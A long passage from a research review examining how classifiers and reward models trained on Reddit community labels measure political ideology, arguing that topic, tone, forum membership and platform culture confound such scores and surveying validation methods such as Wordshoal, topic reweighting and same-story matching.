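Speeches are harder to scale than manifestos, because politicians also use them to discuss procedure, answer opponents and raise local matters. Peterson and Spirling (2018), in *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*, dealt with this by training classifiers to predict whether a speaker in the UK House of Commons was Labour or Conservative, using about 3.6 million speeches from 1935 to 2013. They treated accuracy in each session as a measure of polarisation, taking higher accuracy to mean that the parties were further apart.

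Average accuracy was 74%. It fell in the 1930s and reached its lowest point during the wartime coalition, then jumped in 1979 when Margaret Thatcher took office, peaked around 1987 and declined under Tony Blair. This pattern matches the usual historical account, but the quantitative check was much weaker. Accuracy correlated with the left-right distance between the two parties' manifestos at about 0.16, which Peterson and Spirling call reasonable. The manifesto data cover fewer than twenty British general elections, so a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

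They also ran the discriminant test mentioned above. In simulations, adding words with no partisan meaning made the parties look more alike, which could be mistaken for moderation, but it also made each speaker's estimate less precise. In the real speeches, the estimates were not noticeably less precise during the supposed postwar consensus, so uninformative language probably does not explain the low accuracy in those years.

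This test does not rule out topic as an explanation. Peterson and Spirling say that parties are distinguishable partly because their members raise different subjects. They say their method works best where both sides discuss the same subjects, as when a parliament works through an agenda. Other researchers go further and scale speeches within a single debate. Forum users choose their own subjects, so a classifier trained on subreddits does not have this safeguard.

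Niels Goet's *Measuring Polarization with Text Analysis* (2019) compared methods that use party labels with unsupervised methods, which do not, on 6.2 million records of speeches in the House of Commons between 1811 and 2015. Goet concluded that researchers need the labels to estimate polarisation meaningfully. Unsupervised methods depend on ideology being the main source of variation in the texts, and in speeches it often is not. The result fits the contrast between Danish and German manifestos, since Wordfish worked well where the texts were long and full of ideological language.

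The finding is encouraging for reward models, which also use labels, but it supports a narrower claim than their developers make. Polarisation is a difference between two parties, and party labels identify those groups correctly. An ideology reward model assigns a position to a single text, and labels that are good enough to show how far apart two groups are may still produce misleading scores for individual texts.

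### Advice on validation

In a 2013 guide, Grimmer and Stewart argue that researchers should judge a text method by whether it performs a useful task. These methods usually rest on false assumptions about how people write, so checking the assumptions does little to show whether a method works. Validating a supervised method means showing that it reproduces known scores on texts it was not trained on. For an unsupervised method, the researcher must also establish what the recovered dimension is, and must do so again for new texts and contexts. On this advice, a method that worked on German manifestos would need to be validated again before being used on tweets.

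Nobody can observe a party's true position, so Lowe and Benoit used human judgement as the benchmark. Bruinsma and Gemenis do the same, but also measure how well the human benchmarks agree with one another. Experts and coders agreed at 0.75 or more, so a text score that correlates with them at 0.55 is less impressive than it would be if they had agreed at only 0.6.

By the same reasoning, disagreement among annotators limits how strongly a reward model's scores can correlate with their answers. If the annotators' agreement of 0.388 in Shen and Rosé's study is the reliability of one person's answers, even a perfect measure would correlate with those answers at no more than √0.388, or about 0.62. Averaging several people's answers would raise the limit.

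### The Construct Validity Protocol

*The Proxy Presumption* sets out a procedure that Li and colleagues call the Construct Validity Protocol. It begins before anyone computes a score. The researcher defines the construct, lists the confounds to watch for, and collects example texts that experts would place high, low and near the boundary. The researcher then designs the measure to reduce the confounds, for instance by masking names or by comparing each text with a neutral rewriting of it. Finally, the researcher reports evidence on up to five "validity cards":

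1. Stability: the score should change little under defensible changes to the procedure, such as switching to a similar language model.
2. Convergent evidence: the score should agree with an independent measure, whose own reliability the researcher also reports.
3. Discriminant and incremental evidence: topic, style and other confounds should not explain the score, and the score should help predict human judgements of the construct after allowing for those confounds.
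4. Known groups: the score should separate the high and low examples. This card is optional.
5. Predictive evidence: the score should predict outcomes that the construct influences, and ideally fail to predict an outcome that it does not.

Li and colleagues treat the third card as the most important. They demonstrate it with a gratitude score on Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotions. Length and style features explained 2% of the variance in the score, while topic features explained 78%. Adding the score to a model that already used all these features still improved its prediction of the human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

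The example also shows that the test can treat part of the concept being measured as a confound. The "topic" features summarised which words each comment contained, and people express gratitude with words such as "thanks". Together with length and style, these features predicted the human labels almost perfectly on their own, so they must have captured much of the gratitude itself. The 78% therefore does not show that a confound dominates the score.

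Ideology raises the same problem, because a writer's choice between "death tax" and "estate tax" can signal a position. A fair test would need a measure of topic that does not depend on position, such as people's judgements of which issue each text discusses.

Li and colleagues also audited 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social constructs in text. They rated each paper "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven criteria. By the descriptions in their notes, eight of the papers concern political ideology or bias. Ratings on four of the criteria were:

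| Criterion | All 17 papers (yes / partial / no) | Eight political papers (yes / partial / no) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability or stability | 11 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 2 |
| Convergent evidence | 1 / 12 / 4 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| Discriminant evidence | 0 / 11 / 6 | 0 / 5 / 3 |
| Predictive evidence | 1 / 3 / 13 | 0 / 1 / 7 |

The rubric's standard for a "yes" is high. For example, a "yes" on convergent evidence requires an external measure of the same construct, such as legislators' votes if the score is meant to measure ideology. Predicting subreddit labels is listed as an example of "partial" predictive evidence, so a reward model could not earn a "yes" in that category if the only result reported were its held-out accuracy on subreddits.

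Li and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent raters for their audit, and they recommend double coding for future work. At least one entry looks unreliable. Their notes on Baly and colleagues describe labels from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and data from social media profiles, but the only Baly paper in their reference list, *We Can Detect Your Bias*, took its labels from AllSides. They may have confused two papers. The general pattern is more credible than any single rating because the gap between reliability and discriminant evidence is so large.

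### What labels add to the non-identification result

A simple case shows how the proof about unlabelled text in *The Proxy Presumption* works. Suppose that two hidden quantities determine each text, its position c and its topic z, and that they are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Now define

u = (c + z) / √2 and v = (c − z) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and c and z can be calculated from them. A process that generates texts from u and v can therefore produce exactly the same collection as one that uses c and z. A model given only the texts cannot distinguish the two processes. The axis it finds could be position or an equal mixture of position and topic, and more unlabelled text would not show which.

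Li and colleagues prove this for any number of hidden quantities and any rotation of them, assuming normal distributions. The proof shows that a representation can be mixed, but it doesn't establish how mixed any particular representation is.

Community labels remove this ambiguity, but they yield the direction that best separates the communities. Suppose posts in the right-wing forum are on average one standard deviation further right in position (c) than posts in the other forum, and two standard deviations further along the topic axis (z). With the same normal distributions within each forum, the best score for telling the forums apart is c + 2z, plus a constant. Within either forum, position accounts for 20% of the variance in that score and topic for 80%.

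With equal numbers of posts from each forum, this score would identify the correct forum 87% of the time, compared with only 69% for a perfect measure of position. A developer who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would pick the score that mostly measures topic.

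## What a community label records: membership, self-description, votes and platform culture

Anyone who treats a score trained on community labels as a measure of ideology assumes at least that the communities differ in ideology and that their texts express the difference. Reddit labels come mainly from four things people do: posting in a partisan forum, choosing a political tag to display beside their username, voting on comments, and sharing links. Political views influence all four, but so do jokes, arguments, forum rules and the mix of people who use each forum.

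### Posting in a partisan forum

The simplest label treats everyone who posts in a forum as a supporter of its side. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 1,000 popular submissions in each of two American forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They sampled 1,000 commenters from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democratic.

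But people also visit forums to argue. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues, 2022) compared Reddit users by their declared politics and found that right-wing authoritarians devoted a larger share of their comments to r/AgainstHateSubreddits than any other group did. That forum exists to denounce prejudice elsewhere on Reddit, so its regulars presumably lean left. A brief investigation suggested that the regulars had targeted a community the right-wing authoritarians belonged to, and that some conservatives had come to argue back.

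Lee and colleagues tried to remove such visitors by excluding commenters whose comments received more downvotes than upvotes on average. The filter removed 11% of commenters in r/Conservative and 4% in r/democrats. It is imperfect because polite visitors can earn upvotes and loyal members can draw downvotes by criticising the party.

Visitors from the other side do little harm if they write as they do in their own forum. Suppose a post is nine times as likely to come from a conservative as from a liberal, and a tenth of the posts in each forum come from the other side. The post is then only 4.6 times as likely to appear in the conservative forum as in the liberal one, so its ideal pairwise score falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Every post's score moves towards zero, but the order of the posts stays the same. Visitors who come to argue are a bigger problem because they write differently than they do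 in their own forum. If many liberals complain about conservatives in a conservative forum, a model can learn that such complaints are typical of conservatives.

To check their labels, Lee and colleagues drew 25 submissions from each forum and one upvoted comment on each submission. Five of the coauthors read the submission titles and comments and guessed each commenter's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority answer was right for 46 of the 50 comments (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%).

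The result supports the claim that upvoted comments in these two forums usually sound partisan. But all 50 comments came from the partisan forums, and the titles may have helped reveal the forum. The check doesn't show that the commenters sound partisan elsewhere, and nobody asked them how they vote.

Moderators influence membership labels too. If they remove dissenting comments, members appear to agree more than they do. If they ban jokes in one forum but not in the other, a model can treat the resulting difference in jokes as political. Reddit has also closed forums, including r/The_Donald, a popular forum for Donald Trump's supporters. A model trained on old comments could still treat that forum's slang as typical of the right after its members had moved elsewhere.

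### Political tags that people choose

On Reddit, a flair is a tag that appears beside a username. Users of r/PoliticalCompassMemes, a forum for jokes about other people's ideologies, use flairs to show their position on an economic left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Kitchener and colleagues collected the flairs of about 91,000 users who had commented on the forum's most popular posts.

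The flairs are nominally based on the results of an online questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, but users can choose any flair they like. Kitchener and colleagues therefore treat them as self-descriptions. They acknowledge that some people may adopt an opponent's flair to post parodies, but judge the problem minor without measuring it. Some flairs also have meanings specific to the forum. For example, users treat the flair for authoritarians with centrist economic views as fascist, so someone might choose or avoid it for that reason.

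*Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (Colacrai and De Francisci Morales, 2024) studied the same forum and a more serious one, r/PoliticalCompass. Between 2020 and 2022, 258,428 users of the meme forum declared a single ideology and 30,658, or 11%, declared more than one. Some of the second group may have changed their minds and others may have been joking, so the study excluded the whole group.

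They then compared the remaining flairs with a measure of partisanship based on which other forums each person used. The two measures agreed on the left-right axis. This suggests that most users chose their flairs on that axis sincerely, because a flair chosen as a joke would not usually match the forums its user visits. However, both measures come from behaviour on Reddit, so their agreement is only weak evidence of users' policy views. The researchers could not validate the libertarian–authoritarian axis because they had no comparable measure for it.

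Users with left-wing flairs also tended to use forums with younger, less affluent and more female participants than users with right-wing flairs did. A model trained on their comments could therefore learn to treat young people's slang as left-wing. Kitchener and colleagues suspect that most users in their sample are young and live in the United States, so the labels may work poorly for people who are older or live elsewhere.

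### Predicting politics from text that expresses none

Kitchener and colleagues tried to predict users' flairs from two kinds of evidence: the forums where each user had posted, excluding many of the most popular political ones, and the wording of up to 100 comments per user, from any forum except r/PoliticalCompassMemes. The best classifiers had the following accuracy on users outside the training data, with centrists left out. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

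| Evidence | Left or right (baseline) | Libertarian or authoritarian (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Forums used | 82.4% (56.1%) | 82.0% (79.0%) |
| Wording of comments | 73.2% (54.1%) | 80.0% (76.6%) |

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure of 90.63% for the economic axis. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random user from one side above a random user from the other, though the abstract incorrectly calls it accuracy.

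People's choice of mostly non-political forums was thus usually enough to predict whether their flair was left or right, and it was a better predictor than their words. The comparison somewhat favours the forum record, which covered up to 2,000 posts and comments per user, while the text classifiers relied on word counts and averaged word representations. A modern language model might get more from the comments.

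Some of the useful words, like the forums, were not political. "Specific" was as strongly associated with left-wing flairs as "proletariat", and "cute" as strongly as "queer".

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4o to name each person's party from their comments. They excluded comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, then combined each person's remaining comments into one text per forum. On single texts from non-political forums, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score of 0.606, where random guessing would give 0.5. When they classified each person by a majority vote over the texts on which GPT-4o reported the most confidence, the F1 score rose to 0.799.

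The same method scored 0.685 on non-political debates from Debate.org, where users state their party, so these results do not depend entirely on forum labels. Accuracy also remained well above chance after Lee and colleagues removed texts that might contain explicit politics. Conventional classifiers trained on the Reddit labels did worse, reaching at most 0.579 on single texts, so these models could only weakly predict a person's home forum from what that person wrote elsewhere.

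A text can therefore predict its author's politics without expressing a political view. Democrats in the Reddit sample used "EV" and "Rivian", a brand of electric vehicle, disproportionately often when discussing cars. Suppose they used "Rivian" three times as often as Republicans, and both groups wrote equally often. A comment containing the word would then have a 75% chance of coming from a Democrat. An ideal pairwise model with no other information would shift the comment's score to the left by log 3, or about 1.1 points. That would be a reasonable guess about the author, even if the comment was only about the car's tyres.

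The guess makes much less sense for a chatbot, which might mention Rivian because someone asked about electric cars. Averaging thousands of answers would cancel random errors, but if the chatbot often wrote about subjects that Democrats prefer, its average score would still shift left.

Some successful predictions did not rely on such cues. In Debate.org's health debates, both parties used "abortion" about equally often, yet GPT-4o's predictions were confident and relatively accurate on texts containing the word. Since the word alone could not identify the party, GPT-4o presumably used the surrounding argument. A community-trained model can also learn from positions, but its training does not favor them over mentions of electric cars if both predict the label.

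### Among allies and in mixed company

People may write differently among allies than among strangers, even when their views are the same. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) compared how more than a million Reddit users wrote in the two settings. Each user had commented at least ten times in forums dominated by one side, at least ten times in mixed forums such as r/Music and r/Parenting, and never in forums dominated by the other side. Some of the partisan forums are not about politics. For example, r/vegetarian counted as left-wing and r/Hunting as right-wing because of who used them.

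For each side and setting, the researchers trained a word embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in. They scored every word on a partisan scale and a moral scale, then calculated the correlation between the two. A strong correlation means people tended to associate their own side with moral words and the other side with immoral ones.

For right-wing users, the correlation was 0.40 among allies and 0.12 in mixed company. For left-wing users, it barely changed, at 0.24 and 0.25 (ignoring the sign, which depends only on the direction of the partisan scale). The same people wrote in both settings, so a difference in ideology between groups cannot explain the drop among right-wing users.

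Subject matter may explain part of the weaker correlation in mixed forums, because those forums were all non-political. The correlation in right-wing forums about non-political subjects was 0.23, higher than in mixed forums but well below the 0.43 in right-wing forums about politics. This suggests that both subject and audience matter. Mamakos and colleagues also warn that their partisan scale may have been less precise for right-wing users, which would weaken the correlation in mixed forums. The users' politics were inferred from the forums they chose, and Dolan (2025) points out in *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* that the findings assume this choice reflects political identity.

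If the finding holds, a model that compares r/Conservative with r/democrats could learn that moralised language is right-wing. It would then tend to place the same conservative further left in r/Parenting than in r/Conservative, even though their views had not changed.

In the political compass forums, opponents talk to each other. In r/PoliticalCompass, Colacrai and De Francisci Morales found about 10% more replies between left and right than expected if people replied without regard to ideology. Comments between the two sides were also 4 to 7% more toxic than expected, while comments within a side were 8 to 12% less toxic. The meme forum had even more replies between the two sides, but weaker differences in toxicity. A model trained on these exchanges would learn how the left and right argue with each other, whereas one trained on partisan forums would mostly learn how each side talks to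 its own members. The two models could score the same text differently even if every label were sincere.

### What upvotes reward

Votes seem to be a better guide to a community's views than posts, because a visitor can write a comment but the community decides whether to upvote it. Vote counts also depend on timing, since early comments have longer to collect votes. Kumar and colleagues corrected for this in the dataset behind the Left, Center and Right models by treating one answer to a question as preferred to another only if it appeared later and still received at least twice as many upvotes.

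They used these pairs to train preference reward models, which predict the more popular of two answers to the same question in the same forum. One version also received the forum's name. Across 63 political forums, including r/Conservative and a forum for supporters of Bernie Sanders, the name raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.2%. For forums about gender and sexuality, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.5%.

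The small gain from including the forum's name suggests that votes within a forum are a poor source of information about left and right. The gain could be small even if the forums' politics differ, because the question can already reveal the forum, and both answers may come from people who share its politics. Voters would then choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity or wit.

The name made more difference when Kumar and colleagues trained chatbots on the same preferences. They asked people to judge which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given forum. In 87 judgements on 29 questions for r/Conservative, people chose the chatbot given the forum's name 50.6% of the time and the other chatbot 27.6% of the time. The rest were ties. The chatbot given the name had learned something about what r/Conservative users upvote, but the judgements do not separate politics from tone.

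In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of tone. They trained a separate model for each of 13 forums to predict how many votes a comment would receive. Given two comments, these models picked the more popular one 73.9% of the time on average. They then had a language model rewrite comments to change only one feature, such as formality, and compared the predicted votes. For instance, if a model predicts more votes for "thank you" than for "ty!", the difference is attributable to formality because the meaning is the same.

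In r/republican, r/democrats and r/libertarian, predicted votes were nearly constant for formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. In every forum studied, predicted votes were higher for supportive comments than for toxic ones, though the gap varied. These predictions are for machine-written variants, so real users might vote differently, but they indicate that a comment can gain votes through its tone without changing its position.

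Preferences that two forums share should mostly cancel out in a score that compares them, but differences remain. If r/republican and r/democrats both reward formal comments, formality does little to distinguish them. Park and colleagues found a stronger preference for formality in r/libertarian, whose rules encourage detailed explanations, so a model that compared it with r/democrats could learn to treat formal writing as libertarian.

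The choice of forums affects how much platform culture confounds the score. In one study, people who used both r/republican and r/democrats wrote in much the same style in each, but users of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profane jargon and risky trades, wrote more politely and formally in r/stocks. This suggests that platform culture is less of a concern when comparing the two party forums, although the study measured broad features such as politeness and sarcasm, and in-jokes could still differ.

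*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can adopt the perspectives of 30 contrasting pairs of forums, and its target includes both ideology and communication style. Including style is reasonable when the goal is to imitate a community, but a model can then come closer to the target without changing its political position.

### Links shared across hundreds of forums

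The best evidence that community labels can support a measure of ideology comes from *Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos*. It uses links instead of comments and assumes that a video popular in a political forum generally agrees with that forum's politics. This assumption can fail, for example when conservatives upvote a clip of a socialist to mock it.

The researchers began with 424 hand-picked political forums and used patterns of shared videos to find more. They then built a table of 74,038 videos and 685 forums, in which each entry was the logarithm of one plus the video's vote score in that forum, or zero if the video was absent or unpopular there. They applied correspondence analysis, a statistical method that places videos close together if they scored well in the same forums, and used each video's position on the main dimension as its ideology score.

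The method used no labels marking forums as left-wing or right-wing, so the researchers had to establish what the dimension meant. Forums for supporters of Bernie Sanders and Andrew Yang fell on the left, general news forums near the centre, and r/The_Donald on the right. Randomly leaving out a tenth of the forums made little difference to the scores.

They then trained BERT to predict the scores from each video's title, channel name, description and tags. On 9,282 held-out videos, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.891. This shows only that BERT learned to reproduce the scores, perhaps partly by recognising channels from its training data, as Baly and colleagues' classifier did with news outlets.

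Two comparisons with human judgement tested what the scores mean. In the first, people judged which video was more liberal or more conservative in 1,587 pairs where both videos seemed ideological. They agreed with BERT's scores more than 75% of the time when the scores differed by more than 1 (slightly more than one standard deviation). Some of the videos came from outside the Reddit data.

In the second, at least three people rated each of 937 videos on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers dropped videos that were not about US politics and those that split the raters, with at least a quarter on each side, leaving 535. The average rating and BERT's score had a correlation of 0.66, so the ratings explain about 44% of the variance in the scores. The correlation would probably have been lower if the researchers had kept the disputed videos. When the score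 and the ratings for a video fell on opposite sides, the researchers usually concluded that the raters were wrong. They may have been right, but because they developed the measure, their judgment of these disagreements is weak evidence for it.

The final check used the browsing histories of 345 survey respondents who had stated their party and watched political videos on YouTube, and it involved no Reddit data. The median score was −0.36 for videos watched by Democrats and 0.53 for videos watched by Republicans. This gap of 0.89 was nearly twice the standard deviation within either party. Among people who had watched at least five political videos, the gap shrank to 0.57 when each person counted equally, which suggests that a few heavy viewers had widened it.

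This evidence is much stronger than accuracy on held-out Reddit comments, partly because the labels draw on hundreds of forums and the text comes from YouTube. The habits of any one forum therefore have little influence, and BERT could not have learned the slang of Reddit comments. Nakamura and colleagues' Left, Center and Right models have neither advantage, since each relies on Reddit text and on a single forum to represent its side.

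The researchers define a video's ideology as the ideology of the people who have an affinity for it. The viewing histories fit that definition well, but a video can appeal to conservatives without taking a conservative position. The comparisons with human judgement come closer to measuring position, because raters assessed the videos themselves. But none of these checks tested whether the score distinguishes opposing positions on the same subject. Scores varied widely within mainstream news channels such as ABC News and C-SPAN, and the researchers suggest this may be because the channels cover many subjects.

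## Topic: when a score reflects what a text is about

Members of different political forums discuss different topics and hold different views, and both affect the words in their posts. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014), in *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Debate Texts on Heterogenous Topics*, describe this as an identification problem. When two texts use different words, a model based on word counts cannot distinguish a difference in topic from a difference in position on the same topic. The paper ranks four influences on word use from strongest to weakest: language, style, topic and position. The stronger influences tend to obscure the weaker ones, so a researcher who wants to measure positions needs to hold the other three constant.

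Lauderdale and Herzog wrote about models without labels, but community labels don't solve the problem, because the ideal pairwise score is still the sum of a topic term and a position term.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of posts in a left-wing community and 40% in a right-wing one are about guns, and a classifier is trained on equal numbers of posts from each. Someone writes that a local gun shop has moved. If such posts make up the same share of gun posts in both communities, the odds that this one came from the right-wing community are 0.40 to 0.10, or 4 to 1. A well-trained classifier would give a 0.80 probability that it came from there, which a user would read as "conservative". A neutral explainer of gun law would also score 0.80.

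Posts that take a side also start from odds of 4 to 1. The second column below shows how common each kind of post is among the right-wing community's gun posts, relative to the left-wing community's.

| Gun post | Relative frequency | Score | Score with equal topic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends gun rights | 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Takes no side | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mildly favours gun control | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
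| Strongly favours gun control | 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The mild argument for gun control scores as conservative. A post about gardening scores 0.40, which is slightly liberal, only because it is not about guns.

The last column shows the effect of reweighting the training data. In the left-wing community, each gun post counts 2.5 times and every other post 0.83 times. In the right-wing community, the weights are 0.625 and 1.25. Gun posts then make up 25% of both communities, so a post's subject carries no information about which community it came from, and the neutral posts score 0.50.

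The correction also removes the accuracy that the classifier could gain from topic alone. Calling every gun post right-wing and every other post left-wing is correct 65% of the time on the original data, but only 50% on the reweighted data. Selecting models by held-out accuracy would therefore again favour the confounded score.

Reweighting also depends on how narrowly the developer defines the topics. Suppose half of the right-wing community's gun posts are about hunting, compared with a tenth of the left-wing community's. Even after the developer equalises the share of gun posts, a neutral post about deer rifles scores 0.83. Narrower topics would fix this, but each would contain fewer posts, and some would imply a position, as "gun confiscation" does. Reweighting also cannot balance a topic that one community never discusses.

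### How much topic reveals in real texts

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, separated the two influences in speeches to the US Congress. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of a speaker's party and learns only the topic. Between-topic partisanship is the average probability this observer assigns to the speaker's true party. The equivalent figure in the gun example is 0.56. Within-topic partisanship is the same average when the observer instead hears a phrase on a known topic, such as "tax relief" or "tax breaks".

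Across 22 topics, the choice of phrase indicated party much more strongly than the choice of topic did. Phrase choice also accounted for most of the growth in partisan language since the early 1990s.

*Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (Demszky, Garg and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings, inferring each user's party from the politicians they followed. Republicans were more likely to discuss the investigation, and Democrats to discuss laws and policy. But for most of the shootings, the words people used within a topic indicated their party more clearly than the topic did.

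Both results suggest that a model can detect partisan language without relying on topic. But they probably understate the role of topic on Reddit, because forum users choose from a much wider range of subjects than members of Congress or people tweeting about a shooting. Wording within a topic also differs from position, since two people can support the same tax cut and call it different things.

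News outlets can choose their subjects more freely than members of Congress can. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (2023) found that between 2014 and 2022, right-wing media gave more attention to the political system and societal issues than left-wing and centrist media did, while centrist media emphasised foreign news. A classifier trained on outlet labels could therefore learn to classify an article as centrist because it covers foreign news.

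### Is the choice of topic itself ideological?

A defender of these scores could argue that topic is not a confound, because what people choose to discuss reflects their politics. Political scientists have a related idea called issue ownership, which The Monkey Cage's *Issue ownership* (2009) credits to John Petrocik. Voters associate tax cuts with Republicans and environmental protection with Democrats, for example, so each party has a reason to emphasise the issues it owns. *Issue Ownership, Issue Positions, and Candidate Assessment* (Banda, 2016) argues that citizens use these associations to judge candidates. Discussing an issue links a candidate to the party that owns it, which can change how extreme the candidate seems.

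The reply is convincing when a score describes a community or a party. If 40% of a forum's posts are about guns, its members evidently care about the subject, and a measure of the forum's politics can reasonably include its priorities. Topic is weaker evidence of the politics of a single post, because supporters of gun control also write about guns.

It is weaker still for a chatbot, because the user's prompt usually sets the topic. Suppose a chatbot answers every question neutrally, but its answers about guns score 0.80 and all others score 0.40, as in the example. If the share of users' questions that are about guns rises from 10% to 40%, the chatbot's average score rises from 0.44, slightly left, to 0.56, slightly right. An auditor would report a shift across the midpoint even though the chatbot's answer to each question had not changed.

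Open-ended prompts are an exception. If a user asks for a column about the most important problem facing the country, the chatbot chooses the subject, and consistently choosing illegal immigration or climate change is evidence about its priorities. Even a specific prompt leaves some choice, since an answer about reducing violent crime can focus on gun laws or on policing. An auditor can count these choices directly and report them separately from the positions the chatbot takes.

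### Comparing speakers within the same debate

Lauderdale and Herzog's own solution, Wordshoal, compares legislators only with others who spoke in the same debate. It has two stages:

1. Wordfish, the scaling method that needs no labels, estimates a position for each speaker in each debate separately.
2. A factor analysis looks for a single position per legislator that best explains the results across all debates.

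The second stage assumes that

position of speaker i in debate j = α(j) + β(j) × θ(i) + noise

Here θ(i) is the legislator's overall position, α(j) is a starting level for the debate, and β(j) measures how strongly the debate reflects the common dimension. A debate in which speakers differed for unrelated reasons gets a β(j) near 0 and has little influence on θ(i). Because the first stage treats each debate separately, a word can indicate a left-wing position in one debate and a right-wing position in another.

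Lauderdale and Herzog tested the method on 17,254 speeches from 1,541 debates over two terms of the Irish parliament. Holding topic constant removed one confound but exposed another strong influence on what legislators say. Legislators' scores clearly separated government from opposition, rather than left from right. The scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with whether a legislator's party was in government, compared with 0.16 and 0.36 when Wordfish scaled all the speeches together. When the Green Party joined the governing coalition, its average score moved from near that of the main opposition party to near that of the main governing party.

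Wordshoal can also fail if speakers consistently choose different aspects of a debate. If one side always discusses crime in gun debates and the other always discusses hunting, the method can score that difference in topic as a disagreement. It also assumes that legislators' positions are unrelated to their decisions about whether to speak.

To apply the same idea to Reddit, a developer would need threads in which both sides comment on the same question. Partisan forums mostly have separate discussions, so comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats don't come grouped this way.

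Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, developed a method that doesn't need debate labels. It estimates the topics and the authors' positions together, using the formula

expected count of word v = sum over topics k of θ(k) × β(k, v) × exp(x × η(k, v))

In this formula, θ(k) is how much the text discusses topic k, β(k, v) is how common the word v is in neutral writing on that topic, x is the author's position, and η(k, v) is how the word's use changes with that position. In US Senate speeches about guns, "gun" was common in the neutral version of the topic, while "background checks" was more typical of liberals and "constitutional rights" of conservatives.

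Lauderdale and Herzog had warned that a model of this kind separates topic from position only through the assumptions in its formula. Those assumptions worked fairly well for the Senate. Vafa and colleagues compared the estimates with positions computed from senators' votes in three two-year sessions and found correlations of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.61, 0.60 and 0.45 for Wordshoal. These figures partly reflect how differently the two parties vote, since a method can produce high correlations by separating the parties without ordering the senators within them.

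*Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2022) also used a topic-adjusted model of congressional speech. Its estimates of the gap between the parties in each session had an average correlation of 0.77 with the gap in their votes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual senators, because any two series that rise over the same period tend to be correlated.

One error by Vafa and colleagues' model shows how the choice of subject within a topic, in this case immigration, can still affect the result. In one speech, Jeff Sessions, a conservative senator, criticised DACA, a programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived illegally as children. Liberals mention DACA far more often, and the model relied on word counts and could not detect that Sessions opposed it, so it counted the speech as evidence that he was moderate.

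### Matching texts by subject during training

Developers can tell an LLM judge to disregard topic, as in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, where the judge's instructions forbid inferring ideology from topic alone. A standard reward model has no such instructions, so its developer has to remove the topic difference from the training data, for example by pairing texts on the same subject. The training pairs for Nakamura and colleagues' Left, Center and Right models came from different subreddits, so they hold topic constant only if they were also matched by subject.

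The match needs to be close. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, criticise Baly and colleagues' retraining method for matching news articles only by broad topic, so that articles about Japan's economy and Indian troops could both count as "Asia". They instead matched articles from 11 outlets that covered the same story within three days of each other, which produced about a million groups. They then trained a text model on sets of three articles from one group: an anchor, an article from the same political side, and one from the opposite side. The penalty for each set is

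max(0, distance(anchor, same side) − distance(anchor, opposite side) + margin)

The penalty is zero when the article from the opposite side is further from the anchor than the one from the same side by at least the margin. Since all three articles cover the same story, the model cannot reduce the penalty by detecting the subject. It could still do so by recognising an outlet's stock phrases, so a second training objective separated articles from the same outlet about different stories.

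Liu and colleagues compared same-story training with Baly and colleagues' method, applying both to the same news collection. Same-story training had a slightly lower average F1 score on six tests of ideology labels (0.673 versus 0.681) and a higher one on five tests of stance, meaning whether a text is for or against a named target (0.641 versus 0.586).

The stance tests are more relevant here, because a text's target alone does not show which side the text takes. Closer matching was associated with better results on those tests but made little difference on ideology labels, where topic can help. But RoBERTa, the general text model that Liu and colleagues started from, already averaged 0.638 on stance, so same-story training alone added almost nothing. The full version, with extra training on names and emotive words, reached 0.666.

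Matching discards stories that only one side covers, and it doesn't remove differences in emphasis within a story. When Trump caught COVID-19, for example, a left-wing outlet wrote about his honesty, while two right-wing outlets wrote about his recovery.

### Testing on topics left out of training

A developer can test how much a score depends on familiar topics by leaving some of them out of training, whatever the training method. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, did this with classifiers trained on tweets. People had labelled the tweets left, center or right on twelve political issues, based on content rather than the community each tweet came from.

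When the same issues appeared in training and testing, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on political news reached an F1 score of 0.50. On issues missing from training, the score fell to 0.28, and the share of left or right tweets that the classifier assigned to the opposite side rose from 33% to 61%. Picking among the three labels at random would have reversed only a third of these tweets, so what the classifier had learned about the old issues was often misleading on the new ones. Training it to recognise the themes of news articles did not help.

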